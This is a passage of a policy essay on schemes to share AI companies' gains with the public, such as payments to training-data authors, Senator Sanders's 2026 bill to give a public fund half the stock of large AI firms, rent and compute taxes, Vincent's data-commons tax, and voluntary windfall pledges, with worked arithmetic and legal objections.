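These schemes pay copyright owners, but many contributors to the training corpus have no copyright they could enforce. The administrator of the *Bartz* settlement sent notices to 594,945 possible claimants, or about one for every 14,000 people alive. The engineer in Lisbon whose repair manuals trained the imaginary model deserved the whole $100 under payment for use, but she probably would not have received a notice, because few Portuguese authors register their work with the U.S. Copyright Office.

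People who write on Reddit own the copyright in their posts but have given the company permission to license them, so Google's $60 million goes to Reddit. Wikipedia's editors let anyone reuse their articles on certain conditions, the heirs of writers whose copyrights have expired can't claim anything, and the farmer in Malawi never wrote anything. Goetze, who regards training without consent as theft, could say that some of these people were wronged, but they would still have no practical way to collect. Paying everyone who ever posted anything would reach the living writers among them, but the sums would be tiny.

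Copyright also protects the way an author expresses something, but not the facts and methods, which account for much of a model's value. A chatbot explaining how to bleed a radiator may draw on hundreds of manuals without copying a sentence from any of them, and the plumbers who worked out the method may have written none of those manuals. If inherited knowledge belongs to everyone, a developer that paid every author in full would still owe something for it. If the objections to common ownership are right, the developer owes nothing for that knowledge, and only authors have claims based on the training corpus.

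RadicalxChange wants to give equity to contributors and a separate stake to the public. The two payments are compatible, but they draw on the same income. If a company with $100 of profit had to pay $30 to authors first, a public fund entitled to half of the remaining profit would collect $35 instead of $50.

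## The American bill to take half the stock of AI companies

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give the public half the stock of every large AI company. In its opening findings, Sanders accuses a few very rich owners of, in effect, stealing what hundreds of millions of people had written and made. But the bill sets aside nothing for authors, so a novelist whose books trained the models would receive no more than an accountant. Sanders bases the public's claim on common ownership, describing AI as a public resource that gets its value from humanity's collective intelligence.

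### Half of every company

A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones and give them to the Treasury, which would pass them to a new fund. The company would keep its cash, but each old share would represent half as large a stake in the company. The fund would receive half of each class of shares, so a founder who held 60% of the votes through special shares would keep 30%. A company that handed over too few shares would owe the fund a 60% stake. The bill would take effect 90 days after becoming law, while Meidner's Swedish plan would have needed decades to acquire half of a typical company.

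Sanders calls the levy a one-time tax, but it would also apply to every later issue of shares, including shares issued to pay staff. Suppose a company is worth $1,000 after the levy, split equally between the fund and private owners, and it needs $100 for chips. A new investor puts in $100, so the company is worth $1,100 and the fund must own $550 of it. The investor will pay only if the new shares are worth $100, which leaves the earlier private owners with $450, or $50 less than they had before.

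This would be expensive for OpenAI, which still spends far more than it earns. Developers would have a strong reason to borrow instead. They would also have to be careful about buying back shares, because if only private owners sold, the government would end up with a majority.

The levy would cover companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other hardware, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It would therefore apply to NVIDIA as well as OpenAI. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that it would probably cover companies well beyond the industry's leading firms.

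The threshold also creates a cliff. If a company is worth ten times its sales, its owners hold $1.99 billion when sales are $199 million, but only about $1 billion when sales reach $201 million. They would have to nearly double sales to recover the loss, and some might prefer that the company stop growing.

A company such as Google, which does much besides AI, would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and only that business would pay the levy. The new company could not lend to firms outside AI, enter joint ventures with them or share directors with them. No firm in another line of business could hold it. Read literally, that rule would force Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI. Ninety days is a short time for such a separation. The telephone company AT&T took two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in January 1982.

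Companies could not easily escape the bill by moving abroad. It would still treat a company as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income stayed in the United States. But companies with substantial business in their new country would be exempt, and founders could start new companies abroad.

### Seven commissioners with half the votes

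An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate seven commissioners, no more than four from one party, and the Senate would confirm them. One would represent workers and another public safety or national security. The others would include experts in fund management, AI and privacy. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, or work for one within five years of leaving the commission.

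Sanders's office says the candidates would come from a bipartisan list. But under the bill, the Senate majority leader would write the lists for four seats, and the Speaker of the House would write them for the other three. Senior members of the minority party would have only a right to be consulted, and on just five of the seats. If one party held both chambers, it could choose all the candidates, including those from the other party.

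With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal at a shareholders' meeting, but would need at least one private shareholder's support to pass its own. It would place as many directors on each company's board as its shares allowed. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it placed could pursue these goals even if doing so reduced profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

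This largely addresses Furendal's worry that a public fund without votes would leave companies' political power untouched. It would also lower the value of all the shares, including the fund's own, because investors pay less for a company whose directors may put other goals ahead of profit.

### The promised $1,000

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office said that a 5% yearly payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000:

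5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion a year

$350 billion ÷ 340 million people = about $1,030 each

The division is right, but it leaves nothing for the health care, education and housing that the bill also lists as uses of the money.

The $7 trillion is harder to check, because Sanders's office did not explain how it reached the figure. Half of OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth $1.3 trillion at their latest valuations of about $1.25 trillion and $1.4 trillion. Half of NVIDIA, valued at about $5 trillion, would add $2.5 trillion. The remaining $3.2 trillion would have to come from other hardware makers and from AI businesses that have no market price of their own because they are inside companies such as Google and Amazon. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab*, valued half of the top seven AI companies at around $2.5 trillion,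 which would pay about $370 a person.

The bill would not guarantee a payment either. It authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, less administrative costs, but Congress would still have to vote for the money, as Alaska's legislators must vote for the state's dividend.

The fund would also have trouble finding $350 billion in cash. Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that AI companies do not usually pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares. NVIDIA's operating profits are running at about $310 billion a year, and even if it paid out all of that, the fund's half would be $155 billion. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to 30% within ten years, and it would lose its power to block decisions.

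Sanders's office says that AI companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who relied on the yearly payment would lose part of it.

### The case for taxing in shares

The idea came from two American law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, in their 2025 paper *Sharing the Algorithm*. They argue that AI companies used authors' work and everyone else's data without consent, and that the public should have a share of what resulted. They cite a settlement with Clearview AI, which built a facial-recognition database from photographs on the web. The settlement, which a judge approved in March 2025, gave the people in the case a 23% stake in the company.

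Bearer-Friend and Polcz prefer shares to cash for several reasons. A tax on profits collects nothing from a company that loses money for years while its value rises sharply, and a company can move its profits abroad. Issuing shares is routine for large firms and uses no cash. Shares also carry votes, which would let the public influence decisions before harm occurs instead of regulating afterwards. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also want the shares to make up for some of the tax revenue that governments lose when AI replaces workers.

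But the bill goes further than their proposal. They wanted the public to have a voice without a controlling stake, and they made the tax one-time because a yearly tax would eventually give the public control. They didn't set a rate, but said it should balance public influence and compensation against lost private investment. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they still welcomed Sanders's bill as their idea put into practice.

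Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a tax paid in shares before either of them. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he suggested that large companies of every kind pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares to an American Equity Fund, and that landowners pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. Every adult citizen would receive money and shares from the fund, and Altman estimated that these payments could reach about $13,500 a year within a decade. Like Bearer-Friend and Polcz, he argued that companies can disguise profits or move them abroad.

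Altman's rate is lower than Sanders's, but the public would still own half of every covered company after about 27 years if nobody sold any shares. Altman proposed making any sale or pledge of future payments unenforceable, which would have protected poor families from selling early, as Russians did with their vouchers. They could still have sold shares they had already received.

### OpenAI's offer and the White House

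OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in 2026 that would give every citizen, including people who own no shares, a stake in AI-driven growth. Sanders quotes the proposal in his bill as evidence that the industry supports him. Bearer-Friend and Polcz report that after Sanders announced his plan, Altman met him and agreed in principle with some public ownership, but not 50%.

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share to a fund modelled on Alaska's. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* described the talks as early and "conceptual".

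The table shows what each stake would pay if the government divided 5% of its value among 340 million Americans every year.

| Public stake | Value | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill, by his office's estimate | $7 trillion | $1,030 |
| Half of OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.3 trillion | $195 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $133 billion | $19 |
| 5% of OpenAI at its March valuation of $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $6 |

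Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported in June that President Trump was also discussing government stakes in AI companies, though voluntary ones. His officials considered putting the shares into a sovereign wealth fund or into "Trump Accounts", investment accounts for children that a 2025 law created, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*.

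Bearer-Friend and Polcz regard a voluntary deal as a bribe, in which companies would hand over shares and the administration would hold back on regulation. They expect the government's shares to carry no votes, and the next president could give up the shares. They say companies should also prefer a law, because it would be more predictable than dealing with an administration whose directives had forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline.

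By early December 2026 neither plan had become law. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) noted that the White House had released no details of its own plan as of July. In October the blogger Cameron still discussed both plans as proposals in *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026).

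### Is it a tax or a taking?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that seizing half of a business is as plainly a taking as seizing half of a house. The Supreme Court has found a taking in much smaller cases, as when New York required a landlord to accept a cable box on the roof. Somin thinks the seizure would still be a taking if the government called it a tax, because otherwise a government could take anyone's house and call that a tax payable in land-use rights.

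Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that the power to tax lets Congress collect property without compensation, and that a tax need not be paid in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that packers paid in oyster shells. They also argue that the levy would dilute existing shares without confiscating any. This point is weak, because a shareholder loses the same amount whether the government takes half of her shares or doubles the number in existence and keeps the new ones.

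They concede that the main difficulty is whether shares are fungible, meaning interchangeable as dollars are. Courts have tended to treat a general demand for fungible assets as a tax and a demand for a specific asset as a taking. Shares in NVIDIA, which anyone can buy on an exchange, are close to cash, but half the votes in a private company are not. The levy would look more like a tax if companies could pay its cash value instead, but many would then do so, and the government would not get the votes Sanders wants.

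The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. David Schizer and Steven Calabresi argue in *Wealth Taxes Under the Constitution* (2025) that a tax on wealth is a direct tax. If the courts called the levy direct, a state with 3% of the population would have to provide 3% of the revenue, however few AI companies it had. That would be unworkable for an industry concentrated in a few states, so the ruling would in practice block the levy.

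Sanders's bill describes the levy as an excise, a tax on an activity, which the Constitution does not require Congress to apportion among the states by population. *Taxation and the Constitution, Reconsidered* supports him to some extent, finding that the Supreme Court has generally read "excise" broadly and "direct tax" narrowly. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz acknowledge that their tax would probably resemble a property tax in its economic effect. Glogower (2024) would give less weight to the label than to who pays and how severe the burden is, and a levy of half a company is a severe burden. The bill would certainly face a lawsuit, and it seems unlikely to survive unless Congress lowered the rate or allowed payment in cash.

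### Whether investors would expect a second levy

If a levy came as a surprise and nobody expected another, it would not discourage investment, because the owners would already have spent their money. But the bill would also apply to companies that pass its threshold later, so investors could anticipate the levy. Suppose they put $100 into each of ten start-ups, nine fail, and the tenth becomes worth $1,500. Without the levy, they make $500. If the tenth passes the threshold and the fund collects half, they are left with $750 and lose $250.

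Established companies would have a different worry, that Congress might later take another quarter of their stock. Somin also objects, as Watson did to Alperovitz and Daly, that almost every product depends on inherited knowledge, so a drug company could reasonably wonder whether Congress would take some of its stock next.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz admit that the tax would make AI less attractive to investors, but they think the industry is lucrative enough to withstand it. That is plausible for NVIDIA but less so for developers that still depend on investors to cover their losses. Altman's yearly levy of 2.5% would be easier for investors to plan for. It would reduce an expected 12% return to about 9%.

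### A government that profits from companies it regulates

The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders share Senator Bernie Sanders's aims but think public shareholding would work against those aims. They argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that a fund holding NVIDIA stock would have as much interest in selling chips as any private investor. A government that depended on the income might relax safety rules, tolerate monopolies and encourage people to use AI where it does not belong. They point to Norway, where they say dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy. They would rather tax data centres' energy use and have governments build public AI models to compete with private ones.

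Even a small stake could create this conflict. Axios calculated that 2% of a company worth $3 trillion is $60 billion. Washington had delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model only days before the Financial Times reported the company's offer. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted that a government with shares would have a financial interest in such decisions.

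Sanders's bill partly protects against this. The commissioners' goals do not include profit, they must publish their votes, and they may not use the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company. But these safeguards do not bind Congress and the president, who write most of the rules for AI. If voters received $1,000 each a year from AI stock, politicians would hesitate to pass a law that cut its value. Somin raises the opposite danger, that a president would use the shares to control the industry, and asks Sanders's supporters whether they want Trump to have that power.

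Avi-Yonah worries that voters would blame the government for harm caused by companies it partly owned, which might put politicians off the scheme. He prefers a "golden share", which lets a government control important decisions without owning much of the company. The United States already has one in US Steel. A golden share would remove most of the financial temptation, but it would pay the public nothing. Avi-Yonah also criticises Bearer-Friend and Polcz for offering only limited governance rights, though this applies less to Sanders's bill, which would give the commission half the votes.

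### Who would gain and who would pay

The fund would own half of both the chip makers and the developers, so nobody would have to predict which of them would capture the economic rent. It would have no stake in suppliers outside the covered industries, such as power companies, and the bill could hardly force a foreign chip manufacturer to issue shares to the US Treasury.

If competition passed the gains on to users instead, the public would already have most of the benefit, but the fund could not pay everyone $1,000 a year.

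Bearer-Friend and Polcz say that shareholders are most able to pay. This is true of most of the stock, but ordinary workers' pension savings are also at stake. The Congressional Research Service calculates that eight large technology companies make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, the index that many retirement funds follow. Those companies do a lot besides AI, so savers would lose much less than half of what they have invested in them.

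The bill, like Sanders's essay, makes its claim on behalf of all humanity but would pay only people in the United States. If the fund divided $350 billion a year among everyone alive, each person would get about $42. Some foreigners would lose money. Norway's oil fund owns NVIDIA shares on behalf of Norwegians, and the levy would halve the value of that stake.

Other countries could not all claim a share by copying the bill. A hundred governments can each tax a company's sales in their own territory, but if two governments each took half of its stock, nothing would be left for anyone else. The United States would get its half first because the companies are based there, regardless of who wrote the training corpus.

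## Taxes, public investment and voluntary pledges

Sanders's levy would take half of an AI company whether it earned enormous rents or only an ordinary return for its investors. Economists usually advise governments to tax rents and ordinary returns differently. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) applies that advice to an economy in which machines gradually replace human workers.

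### Why a tax on rent leaves investment alone

Suppose investors can earn $8 a year on every $100 they put into other projects of similar risk. A company proposes two data centres that cost $100 each. The first has a rare site next to a power station and would earn $20 a year after costs. The second would earn $9. Without a tax, investors would fund both.

| Tax | Owners of the first keep | Owners of the second keep | What investors build | Revenue |
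|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20.00 | $9.00 | Both | $0 |
| 50% of all income | $10.00 | $4.50 | Only the first | $10.00 |
| 90% of income above $8 | $9.20 | $8.10 | Both | $11.70 |

The country loses a data centre under the 50% tax because the tax cuts into the $8 that investors need, which Korinek and Lockwood call the normal return. The 90% tax applies only to rent, so both projects still pay investors more than the alternatives, and the government collects more. If the 50% tax covered every investment in the country, investors would have no better place to put their money, but people would save less and companies would build less. For a company founded after Sanders's bill became law, giving up half its stock would work much like the 50% tax.

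The example assumes the tax office knows investors need exactly $8. With a risky venture, it can easily count the reward for risk as rent. Suppose a $100 venture has one chance in five of paying back $600 and otherwise pays nothing. It pays back $120 on average, and investors would not accept less, so there is no rent. But the tax office sees only the winner's $500 profit. If it counts everything above $8 as rent and takes half, or $246, investors get back an average of $71 for each $100 and won't back the next venture.

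The state could avoid this mistake by sharing losses as well as gains, as Norway does with its oil companies, but Korinek and Lockwood think it is hard to treat the two equally in practice.

### Taxes on tokens, compute and robots

Korinek and Lockwood expect AI to weaken the present tax system in two stages. In the first, machines do more of the work while people still do nearly all the consuming. Governments now rely heavily on taxing wages, and the most they could raise that way would shrink:

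maximum wage-tax revenue as a share of output = (1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and *ε* measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. If *ε* is 0.5, wage taxes can raise at most half of output when capital receives a third of all income, and less than a tenth when it receives nine-tenths.

Korinek and Lockwood would therefore rely mainly on taxing consumption. A steady sales tax takes the same proportion of spending now as in twenty years, so it does not penalise saving. It also reaches people who live off shares. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the United States would need a rate of about 37.5% to replace all its current taxes. In their model, everyone receives an equal dividend from the revenue, regardless of who wrote the training corpus.

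In the second stage, AI systems own most of the capital and use much of its output for their own purposes, such as building more machines. A tax on human consumption would miss that output, so the state would have to tax the machines' capital. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, since a larger harvest now means less growth later. In their simplest version, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%. With very fast growth and people less willing to wait, it rises to about 11%.

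This is how they sort the taxes that others have proposed for AI:

| Tax | What it falls on | When they favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that consumers buy | Consumption | First stage |
| Robot services for households, such as cleaning | Consumption | First stage |
| Owning chips and data centres (a compute tax) | Capital | Mainly the second stage |
| Owning robots | Capital | Mainly the second stage |

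The proposal would exempt businesses from the token tax, because a law firm that paid it, for example, might avoid AI even where AI did the work more cheaply. A token tax on consumers would also miss much of the returns from AI, because developers would probably pass part of it on in higher prices, which would reduce users' own benefit.

A compute tax has a similar flaw, because it makes chips more expensive for everyone who builds with them. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that a government could tax any monopoly rents chip makers earn without discouraging investment. Such a tax would reach NVIDIA's profits, where AI's clearest rents are today, more directly than a tax on each data centre.

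### Vincent's tax on unexplained capability

None of these taxes depends on where a model's abilities came from. In a June blog post, Vincent (2026), who co-wrote a 2021 report on data dividends, proposes one that does. The tax would be based on the presumption that a very capable AI system gets much of its value from the data commons, by which Vincent means Wikipedia, public-domain books, open-source code, public posts and similar material. The more capable the system, the larger the presumed share. A company could reduce its tax by proving that particular abilities came from data it licensed or acquired on other fair terms.

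To do this, the company would list its data sources, show how it obtained each one and how much it used, and run experiments to measure how much each source contributed. Independent auditors would check the evidence under rules set by the tax authorities.

In Vincent's example, a system earns $10 billion in rent a year and the presumed share is 50%, so $5 billion is taxable. If the company accounts for half of the data's contribution, the taxable amount falls to $2.5 billion. The table below adds an invented tax rate of 40%, along with a weaker and a stronger model that earn the same rent.

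| Data's contribution that the company accounts for | Tax on a weaker model (30% presumed) | Tax in Vincent's case (50%) | Tax on a stronger model (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.2 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Half | $0.6 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.4 billion |
| All | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A tax of $1 billion would pay each American about $3.

Vincent offers the 50% as a placeholder and says we just need to pick a number. The 50% matches the largest share the corpus received in the earlier Shapley examples. Capability is also a rough guide to what a company took. If two developers train on the same web archive and one spends ten times as much on chips, it will probably get a better model and a higher presumed share, although it took nothing more from the commons. Vincent accepts that capability may eventually stop being a good proxy for dependence on data.

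The tax relief might also reward developers for paying middlemen rather than writers, if a licence like Google's with Reddit counted as fair acquisition. Auditors could refuse relief unless the money reached the writers, but they would then have to judge thousands of contracts.

The experiments are also easy to manipulate. Suppose a newspaper's facts also appear on free websites. Removing the newspaper's articles from the training data would barely hurt the model, but removing them after the free copies would hurt it a lot. A company that wanted credit for its newspaper licence would therefore remove the free copies first. It would also have a reason to make its model do badly on the tests that set its tax. Vincent considers the auditors' independence critical and says the whole scheme fails if companies capture them.

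The scheme would need rules against other forms of avoidance. Vincent wants synthetic data to inherit the obligations of the models that produced it, so a developer could not avoid them by training on its older model's output. He would tax revenue where customers use the system as well as where the company trains it. But because the tax falls on rent, rent would still have to be measured, and OpenAI would pay nothing today.

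The proposal may be most valuable for the evidence it would produce. Taxing undocumented data on worst-case assumptions would give developers a strong reason to disclose more about what they trained on.

### Naming a price and having to sell

Under partial common ownership, an owner names a price for their property, pays a yearly fee based on that price, and must sell to anyone who offers it. The tax office therefore doesn't have to value the property. RadicalxChange suggests applying this to AI models above a certain level of capability, with the fees going to a public fund.

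Suppose a model is worth $100 billion to its developer and the annual fee is 5% of the value the developer declares. Declaring the full value means paying $5 billion a year. Declaring $60 billion would save $2 billion a year, but a buyer could then force a sale at that price, $40 billion less than the model is worth to the developer. Understating the value therefore saves money on average only if the chance of a forced sale is below one in twenty each year.

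Taiwan used a system like this for land from 1954 to 1977, with the state as the only possible buyer. RadicalxChange argues that a single buyer is enough if it has the money and follows clear public rules. By the arithmetic above, it would also need to be willing to buy regularly, because buying one underpriced model every fifty years would not deter owners from underpricing.

The highest bidder for a plot of land is often the person who can make the best use of it. RadicalxChange doubts this holds for AI, since the highest bidder for a model would be whoever could earn the most from it, perhaps in ways the public would want to prevent. It therefore suggests that a public trust own the model and license it only for approved uses, to operators who have passed a safety check. This would keep out the worst bidders, but the licence would still go to the approved operator who expected to earn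 the most.

A more serious difficulty is that land exists whether or not anyone taxes it, but new models require investment. A 5% yearly fee on a model's whole value would fall on the normal return on investment as well as on rent. It would reduce an expected return of 12% to about 7%, and some developers would not build. RadicalxChange's claim that such a system can reduce inequality and raise growth is much more plausible for building plots than for AI models.

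### Governments that buy shares

Korinek and Lockwood favour public investment in AI companies, partly as insurance against losing wage tax revenue. If AI replaces most workers, that revenue will shrink just as the government's shares become very valuable, whereas if AI falls short of expectations, the shares will do badly but wage taxes will keep coming in. Korinek and Lockwood prefer buying shares to a surprise tax on existing wealth, which owners would see as expropriation.

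A government that has something companies need may get shares in them on better terms than Norway, which pays the market price. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British Labour MP Byrne (2026) proposes a permanent National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help create private wealth. He reports that 315 data-centre projects have applied to join the electricity grid and that Microsoft has received connection dates as late as 2033.

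Early grid connections are scarce in the same way as Henry George's building sites. A government could ask an AI company for shares in return for one, and the company would in effect be paying rent for something the public controls. But the government would then have a reason to keep the queue for connections long. *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* (Byrne, 2026) also counts planning permission, government purchases and the workers who find new uses for AI among the public's contributions. Byrne's case mostly concerns what the state and its workers will supply from now on.

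A proposal in LabourList (2026) would create a separate National Data Wealth Fund to license public datasets in return for royalties, a share of revenue or company stock. This is close to Alaska's model because the state controls the data before any company trains on them.

Britain already invests directly in AI companies, on a small scale. It launched its Sovereign AI fund in 2026 with £500 million. Each company it backs receives between £1 million and £10 million and up to a million chip-hours on public supercomputers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026). A million chip-hours is about three-quarters of what the Allen Institute used to pretrain its larger Olmo 3 model. Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* explains that the fund invests in young companies on commercial terms, so taxpayers share in some of the gains.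 In October the government promised another £60 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The total comes to about £8 for each of Britain's roughly 70 million people.

The American government similarly agreed in August 2025 to turn $8.9 billion of grants for the chip maker Intel into about 10% of the company's stock.

Universal basic capital would give the shares to individuals instead. Korinek and Lockwood list it among the measures a government could take before the first stage begins, because people who already own part of the AI industry would gain as wages fell. The United States has a small version called Trump Accounts. The Treasury deposits $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the accounts invest in funds that follow American share indexes. In an account that follows the S&P 500, more than $400 of the $1,000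 goes into eight large technology companies. At a 7% return, the deposit would grow to about $3,400 by the time the child turns 18. Taxpayers supply the money, so the companies give up nothing. A young adult who needs cash can then sell the investment, as many Russians sold their vouchers.

### Promises made before the money arrives

A company can also promise to share its gains without a law requiring it. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding commitment to give away part of any profits that are extremely large compared with the world economy. A company would sign while such profits were still unlikely, so the promise would cost it little at the time. Because the company owes nothing until it earns such profits, signing before its rivals is much less of a disadvantage than paying into the Cali Fund when they do not.

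Suppose, using invented terms, that a company pledged 20% of its annual profits above 0.1% of world output (roughly $120 billion). OpenAI would owe nothing now. NVIDIA, at its current pace of about $310 billion a year, would owe $38 billion, or about $4.60 for every person alive. But NVIDIA has little reason to sign such a pledge today, since it is already earning the windfall.

A company that signed a pledge early would have a strong reason to escape it once the money came in. It could try to renegotiate, or earn its profits through a company that had not signed. OpenAI's history shows the risk. In 2019 it capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

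The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a large stake in the company instead. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion of OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, which made it the largest American charity by assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Its shares were about 26% of the company in October 2025. New investors have probably reduced that percentage since, but OpenAI's rising valuation has almost certainly made the stake worth more.

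The OpenAI Foundation gave away $41 million in 2025, or about 0.02% of what it held at the end of the year. That is a poor guide to its future giving, because it started the year with only $14 million and received its stake in October. It has since hired staff and named disease research and the harms of AI among its priorities. Giving away 5% of the $167 billion each year would come to about $8 billion, or roughly a dollar for every person alive. American law requires most private foundations to give away roughly that proportion, but the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation.

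The foundation also has a special share that lets it choose almost all of the company's directors. The campaigner Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and keep this power. This power might ease Furendal's worry about income without control, but the public does not choose the people who run the foundation. California's attorney general approved the restructuring on condition that the foundation keep operating as a genuine charity, and has since confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

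OpenAI's offer of stock to the US government is another voluntary pledge. The company had reportedly discussed the idea with the White House for more than a year (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the developers want insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. If so, the public would be giving something in return for the shares.

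### Which schemes depend on the training corpus

If a company had a very profitable model that learned without any human work, as AlphaZero learned chess, a tax on rent, a token tax and a fee on a price the company names itself would treat it exactly like OpenAI. A government could still buy the company's shares, and the company could still sign a Windfall Clause. Byrne's fund could claim a share if the company used a public grid connection, and the data fund could claim one only if the company had used public datasets.

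Vincent's tax would charge this company nothing once it had documented its training. It is the only one of these schemes that needs the argument from collective output, because without it there is no reason to tax rent from undocumented data more heavily than other rent. The argument also affects who should receive the money. A national government can consistently tax rent and spend the proceeds at home. Because the data commons crosses borders, Vincent would prefer a single global fund, but he thinks it more realistic for national funds to pass part of their revenue to global public goods.
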